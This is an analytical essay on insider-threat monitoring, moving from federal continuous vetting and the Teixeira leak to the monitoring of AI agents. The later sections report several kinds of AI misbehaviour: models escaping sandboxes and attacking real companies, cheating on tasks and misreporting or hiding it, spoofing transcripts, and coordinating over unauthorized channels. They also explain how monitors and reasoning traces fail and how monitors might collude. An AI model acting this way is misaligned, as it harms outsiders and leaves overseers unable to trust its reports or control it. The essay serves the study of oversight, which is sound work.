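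In 2010 the Army intelligence analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of government documents, using access that came with the job. President Barack Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which directed agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programs and created a task force to guide them. National standards issued the following year required agencies to monitor user activity on those networks.

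Continuous vetting had a different origin. For decades the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. In between, it relied heavily on employees and their supervisors to report problems. In September 2013 a contractor with a Secret clearance killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him several times before, and later reviews recommended more frequent checks.

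In 2018 the government began Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of how it vets staff. Agencies had enrolled the whole national security workforce in an early version of continuous vetting by late 2021. At the end of June 2026 DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026. The council is the group of senior officials in charge of the reform.

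Other federal workers are joining more slowly. Agencies were supposed to finish enrolling "public trust" staff by September 2025, but only 54 percent were enrolled by June 2026. These are employees whose misconduct could damage confidence in the government without endangering national security. The council expects to cover the full workforce, including people in low-risk jobs, by September 2028.

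### What an alert is worth

DCSA continuously vetted about 4.18 million people in fiscal year 2025. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the last three months of 2025 gives an average of 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people each quarter. Together these figures imply about 47,000 such alerts a quarter. An alert is "new" if no one, including the employee, had already reported the matter. The report also charts alerts about matters already reported, but it prints no counts, so it is hard to state precisely what share of all alerts are new.

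An actionable alert gives security staff something to follow up, but it doesn't establish that the person is a spy. Suppose that 100 of the 4.18 million people are spies (an invented number) and that every one of them sets off an alert this quarter. If each alert concerns a different person, about one in 470 alerts would point to a spy. As in the polygraph calculation, nearly everyone flagged would be loyal. In practice, many spies would set off no alert, since a careful spy avoids arrest and may pay bills more promptly than before.

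Agencies vet employees to catch spies, but also to learn whether someone with access to weapons has become violent or whether an employee needs help with debt or alcohol. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problematic behavior three years earlier than the old system of periodic reinvestigations for high-risk positions, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The seven-year estimate looks high, because a check every ten years would find problems five years late on average if they arose at a steady rate, though overdue reinvestigations would add to the delay.

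The arrests that officials cite are also weaker evidence than they seem. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes two examples from William Lietzau, then DCSA's director. In one, DCSA validated an alert five and a half years before the person's next reinvestigation, and an arrest followed. In the other, a terrorism alert arrived in January 2021, three days after the person was enrolled, but another government agency was already investigating them. Vetting was useful in that case because it got the information to DCSA, but it wasn't how the suspect was first identified.

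Agencies also seem to count alerts differently. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter. It classed 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent, or more than 10,000, as high. The department has roughly a quarter of a million employees, so even allowing for contractors there were roughly one or two alerts per person, compared with DCSA's rate of about one new actionable alert per 88 people. The department is probably counting every automated match, including many that DCSA would filter out or that someone had already reported.

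### A growing queue

Reviewing alerts takes people and time. The Department of Homeland Security's average review took 13 days. At DCSA, the number of pending investigations into issues raised by alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. New cases therefore arrived faster than investigators closed old ones, but the figures don't measure how many cases DCSA opened or how many employees had done anything wrong.

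Several things could have caused the rise. The enrolled share of public trust staff jumped from 35 to 54 percent that quarter, and new enrollees may have years of unexamined records. Agencies have also been moving staff to vetting that checks more sources. The council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY24 Q2* (2024) attributed an earlier jump in alerts to similarly mundane causes: a large batch of investigative files, adjustments to data sources, and more reports from employees and security managers.

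Delay does harm whether or not the employee has done anything wrong. A dangerous employee may keep working while the case waits. Jamison reports that LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor Mantech, complained that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. Coleman asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve company security officers, who may be able to clear up simple misunderstandings. At the same meeting, DCSA said it has trouble reaching some of the people who set off alerts.

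The council rated the government's progress on risk management "Poor" for the quarter, down from "Fair" two quarters earlier. It blamed delays in improving continuous vetting. The rating measures whether the reform is meeting its targets and deadlines. The council doesn't publish a measure of how many dangerous employees vetting catches.

Federal statistics on security clearances may be unreliable. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 305 of them from seven agencies, covering continuous vetting, investigations and processing times. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reported that 39 percent were inaccurate and another 24 percent incomplete. Half of the inaccurate ones were off by 50 percent or more. All the statistics dated from one quarter of 2024, so newer figures may be better.

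GAO also found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, used the data to assess progress only on speed. Speed can show that an agency closed cases faster, but not whether it was right to close them.

### Jack Teixeira

In the best-documented recent failure, Jack Teixeira's colleagues noticed warning signs and did too little about them. Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified information on Discord, a chat service, first by typing it out and later by posting photographs of documents. FBI agents arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

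Teixeira had a real Top Secret clearance and a job that gave him access to a top-secret network. According to court filings, the police had refused him a firearms permit because of remarks about violence he made at school, and in a later application he cited his position of trust with the government as evidence of his character.

The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, found that members of his unit had information about as many as four instances of questionable behavior. Colleagues once saw him write on a sticky note while viewing classified intelligence. They confronted him, but nobody verified what the note contained or told security officials. Supervisors recorded some of their concerns in memos. They told him in September 2022 to stop taking notes on intelligence, and the next month to stop exploring it in depth. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him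 reading material unrelated to his job.

A few people in the unit knew most of this. The inspector general found that they deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that if they had reported everything, security officials would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

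The unit's habits also made Teixeira look less unusual. It encouraged computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so they would understand the mission they supported, which made it harder to tell a technician's normal curiosity from snooping. On night shifts a few people worked with little supervision, and nobody monitored what they printed. Comparing an employee with peers works poorly when the group has no clear idea of what its members need to see.

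Computer records did help once the leak was public. According to an FBI affidavit, one agency's logs showed that Teixeira had opened a document about a day before someone posted its contents online. Another agency's logs showed that he had searched a classified network for the word "leak" on April 6, 2023, the day the story broke in the press. These records were strong evidence against someone investigators already suspected. Picking him out in advance would have been harder, because computer staff have legitimate reasons to open many kinds of files.

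In July 2023 the Pentagon announced plans for a central office to oversee user activity monitoring. More monitoring might have flagged Teixeira's reading or printing earlier. But an alert would have helped only if someone was willing to act on it, and his supervisors had already seen him misuse his access.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the supervisors too harshly. Nobody has counted the airmen who took notes or asked too many questions but leaked nothing. If there were many, each sign alone was weak evidence. Repeating the behavior after a direct order to stop was much stronger evidence, since most innocent people would have complied. But only someone who had all the reports together could have seen that pattern.

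### Tests on simulated companies

Employers rarely share logs of what their staff do, so researchers mostly test detectors on data from simulated companies. They usually use the CERT dataset, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University created. Software generated its logins, emails, web visits and file accesses, then added the attacks.

Researchers often summarize the results with an F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate (which they call recall):

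F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, while one that finds every attack but raises as many false alarms as correct ones scores 0.67.

Detectors do very well on CERT, partly because the company it simulates is so artificial. One of its emails, for example, is a jumble of sentences about the ballet *Sylvia*. Yu and colleagues asked five security experts to rate the realism of sample log entries from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, while logs from a contest between teams of university students averaged 4.25.

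Yu and colleagues built a more realistic alternative, ChimeraLog, in which language models play the employees. Each simulated employee has a role and a personality, plans their working day, attends meetings and writes emails. Some also carry out one of 15 types of attack alongside their normal work. The researchers simulated a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, each with 20 staff, for a month. The experts gave these logs an average of 4.20.

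According to the paper's abstract, four existing detectors averaged an F1 of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on ChimeraLog. The detailed results are lower, at about 0.93 and 0.76, but the gap between the two datasets is almost the same. The finance company was the hardest for the detectors.

The detectors did far worse when the researchers trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other. After training on CERT, three of the four flagged every case in ChimeraLog as an attack, and the fourth did about as badly. They still had F1 scores of about 0.46 because 30 percent of the test cases were attacks, so a detector can get that score without having learned anything useful about the company it is watching.

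Even a high F1 can be misleading when attacks are this common in the test data. A detector with a precision and recall of 0.83 on data where 30 percent of cases are attacks flags about 7 percent of innocent cases. If an employer used it where one working day in 10,000 involved an attack, counting each employee's day separately, then at that rate it would flag roughly 730 innocent days for every day with an attack.

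Yu and colleagues conclude that training on ChimeraLog prepares detectors better for unfamiliar data. That was clearly true of one detector, which kept an F1 of 0.74 to 0.80 when they tested it on CERT. The other three fell to between 0.32 and 0.64. Normal behavior in ChimeraLog also depends on which language model simulates the employees. Those simulated by DeepSeek worked until nearly 11 p.m. on average because they kept revising documents without reaching agreement, while those simulated by OpenAI's model finished before 8.

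Another detector also performed worse outside the setting its designers built. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a system that requires several kinds of evidence before it flags anyone. Its best version had an F1 of 0.94 and no confirmed false alarms in the researchers' own simulation. On CERT, a version of the system had an F1 of 0.675 and cut false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6, which is still more than 30 a week. The researchers left tests on real company logs for future work.

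### When two models reach the same verdict

Language models can read messages and logs together, which might help them notice what simpler detectors miss. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from another simulated company. Ordinary software determined what happened each day and kept a list of the true facts, while a language model wrote only the text of messages. This prevents contradictions such as two records giving different times for the same event.

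The test has two main stages. In the first, a model reads the records one week at a time and flags employees who show at least two warning signs. In the second, it reviews each flagged employee's full records and decides whether that person is a threat. Flynt also had each model review an earlier period in which nobody had done anything wrong, to measure false alarms.

DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both had an F1 of 0.80 for their final verdicts. Each identified the two guilty employees in the scored part of the test and accused one innocent person, so precision was two-thirds and recall was 1. But in the period without wrongdoing, DeepSeek flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees, a false alarm rate of 2.1 percent, while Llama flagged 39, or 81.3 percent. An employer that compared only the verdicts could choose Llama without knowing that it had flagged most of the innocent employees.

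Both models accused an innocent employee, Chris, who was a victim of the attack. In the simulation, a malicious employee called Jax phones Chris and tricks him into giving up access to his account. Seventeen minutes later, someone logs in as Chris from an unfamiliar device on a home connection, while Chris carries on with his normal work on his usual device. All ten models connected the call to the login, but only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned that two such different sessions on the same day pointed to an intruder. The other eight still treated Chris as a suspect. A real investigator who made that mistake would blame an employee for having his account stolen.

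The benchmark has only three threat subjects, and the main scores cover just two of them, so one verdict about Chris accounts for the entire difference between 0.80 and a perfect 1.0. The large gap in false alarms is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single simulated company. Newer models may well avoid the error about Chris, and the benchmark would then have too few cases to rank them.

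The third subject, Jordan, carelessly includes a password in shared code. That is only one warning sign, so a rule that requires two would never flag him. Flynt therefore runs a scan for exposed passwords alongside the main review.

### What employers could measure

Agencies have not published detection or false alarm rates for user activity monitoring. They have a reason for some of this secrecy, since knowing what sets off an alarm would help an insider avoid it. But even agencies would struggle to calculate a detection rate from their own files, because they don't know how many insiders they have missed.

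Known cases are a poor substitute because they leave out spies who are never detected. They include only people whom monitoring caught and people who were exposed in other ways, as Teixeira was when the documents he leaked spread online. A count of arrests after alerts would also miss undetected spies, and it would include people whom the police were about to arrest anyway.

False alarms are easier to count. An agency could record how many employees it investigated, how many it cleared and how long each waited for a decision. It could also have a second team review a random sample of closed alerts without knowing the first team's decisions. Contractors are already asking for some of this information, and publishing the totals would reveal little about how the alarms work.

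An agency could estimate its detection rate by staging thefts. It might authorize a few employees to copy harmless planted files, without telling the analysts, and count how many of these thefts the analysts notice. The exercise could test the response as well as the software by including a supervisor who has to decide whether to pass on a worrying report. The results would apply only to thefts like the staged ones, and employees who know they won't go to prison may behave less cautiously than real thieves.

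Decoys can also make alarms more informative. A honeypot is a file, account or computer that nobody needs for work, so an employee who opens one has fewer innocent explanations than one who opens an unusual real file. Some will still open it by accident or out of curiosity. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study how much evidence an employer should require before accusing someone. With the same decoys and the same period of monitoring, a stricter standard means fewer false accusations but more missed malicious insiders. If the employer makes up for that with more decoys or longer monitoring, innocent people have more chances to open a decoy, which can cancel the reduction in false accusations. Where to set the standard depends on how the employer weighs a missed insider against a false accusation.

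## Monitoring AI agents at work

A coding agent, like an employee, needs access to do its job. It opens a company's files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers, and it can use the same permissions to do harm. But a developer can record every step the agent takes, and can also put the same model back into the same situation to see whether it does the same thing again, which no employer can do with a person.

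### What a developer knows in advance

Developers usually know which model they are running, so identity is less of a problem than it was with the North Korean workers. It is harder to know how the model will behave. Its credentials are its pre-release test results, but many of those tests measure skill rather than behavior. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to measure what Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic also tested how its models behave, but those tests gave no warning of the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real companies.

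Customers who can't run such tests have to rely on the developer's assurances, sometimes supplemented by an outside opinion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the pace of research, not misconduct. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the support for METR's conclusions.

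What a model writes about itself is the closest thing it has to an appearance. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares such self-reports with what models did in cybersecurity exercises. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the limits of the task. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. When researchers asked afterward whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models often failed to mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied, but their answers are still a poor guide to what happened.

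Some developers therefore also use a control protocol, a set of rules meant to limit harm even if the model is untrustworthy. These protocols usually include monitoring.

### Actions, results and reasoning

An agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool, for instance to run a program or open a web page. Software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before its next step. A long task can produce a transcript with thousands of steps, too many for people to read, so developers typically have another language model read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for human review.

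Actions are the strongest evidence because they affect the outside world. The results matter because they show what the model had seen when it acted. Deleting a customer's records is worse if an earlier result showed that the customer was real. The reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a task before acting. It can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, which is a kind of evidence that a bank or an employer doesn't have.

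These traces often omit the evidence a monitor needs. AISI found that many models cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides at each step how much to reason, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI left two OpenAI models out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their traces.

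Training can also make reasoning traces less informative. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write better-looking reasoning without behaving any better. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it happened in some training runs because of configuration errors. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, partly to fix such errors.

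Evidence from outside the transcript can fill some of the gaps. One AISI exercise was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This triggered a security alert there. Such an alert doesn't depend on what the model wrote about its intentions.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic built a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they happen. It looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment that is supposed to keep an agent away from other systems. If it flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

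A blocking monitor has to decide quickly, based only on what has happened so far, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding product, makes refusals less disruptive by telling the agent the reason and letting it try something else. After three refusals in a row, the software prompts the user for a decision.

A monitor that reviews a transcript afterward can take more time and see how everything turned out. This matters when the harm comes from a combination of steps. OpenAI found this with an internal model trained to keep working for very long periods. In a July 2026 account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the company explains that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something it would not have approved. OpenAI took the model offline, then restored it with a monitor that can pause a session. When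 the company replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Mowshowitz objects that the model was apparently still inclined to misbehave.

Late review can still prevent harm when a task is long. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a reviewer half an hour behind could have stopped much of the damage. But Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of such transcripts, and it found the earliest incident about seven months late.

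Someone also has to act on a monitor's warnings. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the agents that write code for its own staff. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among OpenAI's most powerful models. It read everything the agents saw, wrote and did, and it covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. The system sent more serious cases to people, who reviewed them within 30 minutes.

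According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming.

Some of what the monitor found was hard to interpret. After hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, one agent began replying with commands that would have deleted the user's files. OpenAI thought the model was extremely confused, while some readers thought it was trying to make the messages stop. The transcript is consistent with either explanation.

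The absence of top-level alerts sets a limit on how common they are. If the system covered 30 million independent runs and one run in 10 million triggered a top-level alert, OpenAI would expect three alerts, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5 percent. With that many runs, the true rate would therefore probably be lower than one in 10 million.

The rate of scheming could be much higher, depending on how much of it the monitor misses. If the monitor catches half of all scheming runs, the same calculation gives a limit of one run in 5 million. If it catches one in 1,000, the limit is one run in 10,000, or as many as 3,000 scheming runs in those five months.

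OpenAI can't measure this detection rate directly without confirmed cases of scheming. It reports that the monitor flagged everything employees had separately reported, along with other incidents. That is an easy test, because employees report only what they notice. Staging misconduct would be a harder test, much like planting files for a few employees to steal. A researcher who worked on the system called such testing a high priority.

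Most of the 0.1 percent of traffic outside the system comes from custom or local setups, so it isn't a random sample. For 30 million monitored runs, it would mean about 30,000 more that nobody monitored.

One reader objected that if OpenAI's latest model started scheming, a copy of it acting as the monitor might not report it. The researcher agreed that OpenAI needed to watch for such collusion and measure it. He still favored using mainly the most powerful models, because the misbehavior OpenAI sees is mostly an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it. He added that OpenAI checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models. But models from one company may share training data and methods, so their verdicts are probably not fully independent.

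A clean record also applies only to the models and tasks it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. About 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's March figures covered ordinary coding sessions, so the attack doesn't contradict them, but they gave no reason to expect it.

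Two METR staff members and a researcher from another organization spent six days investigating at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity, according to METR's statement of scope, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. They found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore need to check transcripts against a log that the agents cannot write to, such as a record of network traffic.

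### Searching 481 million transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. On July 23 it began searching 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In August, staff found a fourth while collecting transcripts for METR. It had happened in January, in a group of runs that the first search had overlooked.

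In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment after widening its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding the four known incidents is a weak test of the search. A search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. Developers also can't count on victims to report what a search misses. When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

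The same outside firm had built all the exercises. Claude's task in each was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. It had spent much of the run trying to get an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

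Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized that the company was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but the quit command didn't work, and it then broke into someone else's machine.

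Mythos 5's reasoning trace contained repeated descriptions of the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these at face value and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

### Why reruns reveal more than reading

The trace has at least two explanations. Mythos 5 may have proceeded because it concluded that everything was a simulation, or it may have already been likely to proceed and called everything a simulation as a result. Both would produce much the same transcript, so reading it more closely can't show which is correct.

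To test whether the model took the harmful step because it believed it was in a simulation or for another reason, researchers returned it to a chosen point in the transcript and changed what it had just seen. They then let it continue many times and counted how often it took that step. If the belief caused the action, evidence against the belief should have made the action less common.

Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. When they added signs that the systems were real, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the systems might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it went outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of reruns with or without those signs. Uploads by the original route stopped only when the researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica. Even then, the model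 looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 percent of reruns.

This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 knew what it was doing. It could have accepted that the systems might be real while thinking they probably weren't, and the explicit statement did change its behavior. But the possibility of harming outsiders was not enough to stop it.

The researchers also showed each result from the original run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so only about 1 percent of the time during the run. The model could recognize the evidence but rarely did so in the middle of the task. Reminders of the task's limits also wore off quickly. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in 40 percent when it came three steps earlier.

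Reruns suggest that Opus 4.7 instead assumed it had permission. It had already accepted that the company was real, and further evidence of this barely changed how often it interacted with the company's system, from 69 percent of the original reruns to 67 percent. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 percent, mostly just reading pages or data, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

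In July, Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop as one reason for cautious optimism about newer models. The most surprising result was that when researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. Anyone who had read only the original transcript would have mistaken a rare good outcome for a typical one.

Researchers can rerun an AI agent's work with one fact changed, which is an advantage over monitoring people, since nobody could repeat Jack Teixeira's night shift that way. The method has weaknesses, though. A rerun begins with a transcript that already contains misconduct, which may encourage more of it. In longer reruns, another model makes up the results of the agent's actions. Language models also grade most of the outcomes. The agent may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Anthropic trusts comparisons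 between versions of a rerun more than any single percentage.

Anthropic has less trust in its tools for examining the model's internal activity. One tool translates that activity into sentences, and in 44 of the 234 actions where the trace called the environment simulated, those sentences indicated that the environment was real. The tool can invent things, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the trace didn't fully match the model's internal activity.

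All of these results come from the company that built the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to staff, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The exercises had run without most of these safeguards, because cybersecurity tests would set them off constantly.

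| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against cyberattacks | Over 40% of steps flagged | Over 40% of steps flagged | Over 40% of steps flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged after the model described the harm | About 50% of actions flagged |

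The offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, would probably have missed the worst incident. Its first stage, another Claude model called Opus 4.8, classified the actions as allowed because of Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning trace and left only the messages, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50 percent.

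Hiding the trace from every monitor would mean missing some incidents. The offline monitor found nothing to flag in the internal research model's actions or results, and caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm in its trace. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the trace and investigate anything that either version flags. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce more false alarms.

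There is no sign that Opus 4.8 made its mistake about Mythos 5 to protect it, which is a worry when models are asked to report their own kind. Opus 4.8 seems to have found a bad argument convincing, and monitors from the same developer might well share that weakness even if none of them is scheming.

The filter against cyberattacks looks best in the table and would have ended the runs, but it may be the least informative because it can't distinguish a permitted exercise from an attack on outsiders. It flagged all three runs almost immediately because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when it scored only the actions, it flagged many that came before the model reached the internet, when the model was still following its instructions.

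Auto mode had the opposite problem with the research model. Auto mode is instructed to allow intended exercises, and this run looked like an ordinary exercise.

Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. It built them after the first incidents and with sandbox escapes in mind, so good results on these transcripts are the minimum to expect. The company doesn't report how often the monitors interrupt legitimate work.

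### How much models differ

As with spies and break-ins, the value of an alarm depends on how common misconduct is, and this varies widely between AI models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

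Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. The table applies these invented rates to both models.

| Share of runs with cheating | Chance that a flagged run is cheating | Chance that an unflagged run is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 42% | 0.08% |
| 62.8% | 99% | 15% |

With the first model, most alarms are false, but a run without an alarm is almost certainly honest. With the second, nearly every alarm is correct, but about one in seven runs without an alarm involves cheating. An employer that switched models but kept the same monitor would have to interpret its alarms differently.

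A developer's name is a poor guide to these rates. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8 percent, but an employer whose work resembled that scenario would see far more cheating than that.

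In Anthropic's own tests, the models' behavior varied widely with the setting. In simulated hacking exercises loosely modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 33 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 27 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. In other coding tasks that the models couldn't finish without leaving their sandbox, Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70 percent of runs, Mythos 5 in 59 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic warns that an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior in the hacking exercises, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

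The measured rate of cheating also depends on how it is counted. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a public set of hacking problems. With the standard instructions, 37.1 percent of the successful runs involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same problems found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Those audits covered different models, and one used a different denominator, but a gap this large suggests that they also missed many cases. NIST cautions that the figures from its own review show what its current tool detected and are not a definite claim about how any model behaves.

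Cheating also spreads between agents that can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, even with no record of earlier work visible. A developer who measures a model's cheating rate on agents working alone may therefore badly underestimate the rate for a team. Catching the first cheat also won't be enough to stop the spread if other agents can still read it.

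## When the monitored party knows how it is watched

Published detection rates mostly come from tests in which the bad party ignored the monitor. The strangers in typing studies typed as they always do, and many of the simulated employees who stole files followed a script. Real wrongdoers may be strategic agents, meaning people or programs that predict how a monitor will respond and act accordingly. A strategic agent can behave well for a long time, so a reviewer needs to know how much a record of good behavior proves.

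### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in 1 percent of its actions, and a monitor catches half of those cases. Each action then has a 0.5 percent chance of raising a correct alarm, so the probability that the agent completes 1,000 actions without a correct alarm is 0.995^1000, or about 0.0067. An honest agent always keeps a clean record if reviewers clear every false alarm. By Bayes' rule, 1,000 clean actions therefore multiply the odds that the agent is honest by about 150.

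An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 actions has a 61 percent chance of the same clean record, which cuts the likelihood ratio to about 1.6. An agent that is waiting for a single valuable opportunity always has a clean record until that opportunity comes, so the ratio stays at exactly 1 no matter how many clean actions are observed before then.

A long record therefore mostly weeds out careless agents. Suppose that of every 100 agents, 90 are honest, 5 misbehave in 1 percent of their actions, and 5 behave well while waiting for a chance to misbehave. Among those with clean records after 1,000 actions, about 5 percent are dishonest, down from 10 percent, and nearly all of them are waiting. The remaining risk depends on how common such agents were to begin with, which can't be learned from the records. Some people do wait like this, as the four North Koreans in the Georgia indictment allegedly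 did.

The same limit applies to tests of AI models. As *where we are on evaluation awareness* explains, many different policies can produce the same passing results on a test, and some of them may diverge in real use.

Tests can also miss misbehavior simply because it is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises this concern, since developers test a model on far fewer tasks than its users give it. In a hypothetical case where a model misbehaves once in a million tasks, 10,000 test runs have a 99 percent chance of showing no misbehavior, but the model would misbehave about 100 times across 100 million real tasks.

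### Inspection games

Monitoring can also prevent misconduct by making people expect to get caught. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Suppose breaking a rule gains an employee 10 if nobody notices and costs her 90 if her employer catches her. Let *q* be the chance that the employer catches her, which is the share of cases it inspects times the share of violations that an inspection detects. Her expected gain is

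10(1 − *q*) − 90*q* = 10 − 100*q*

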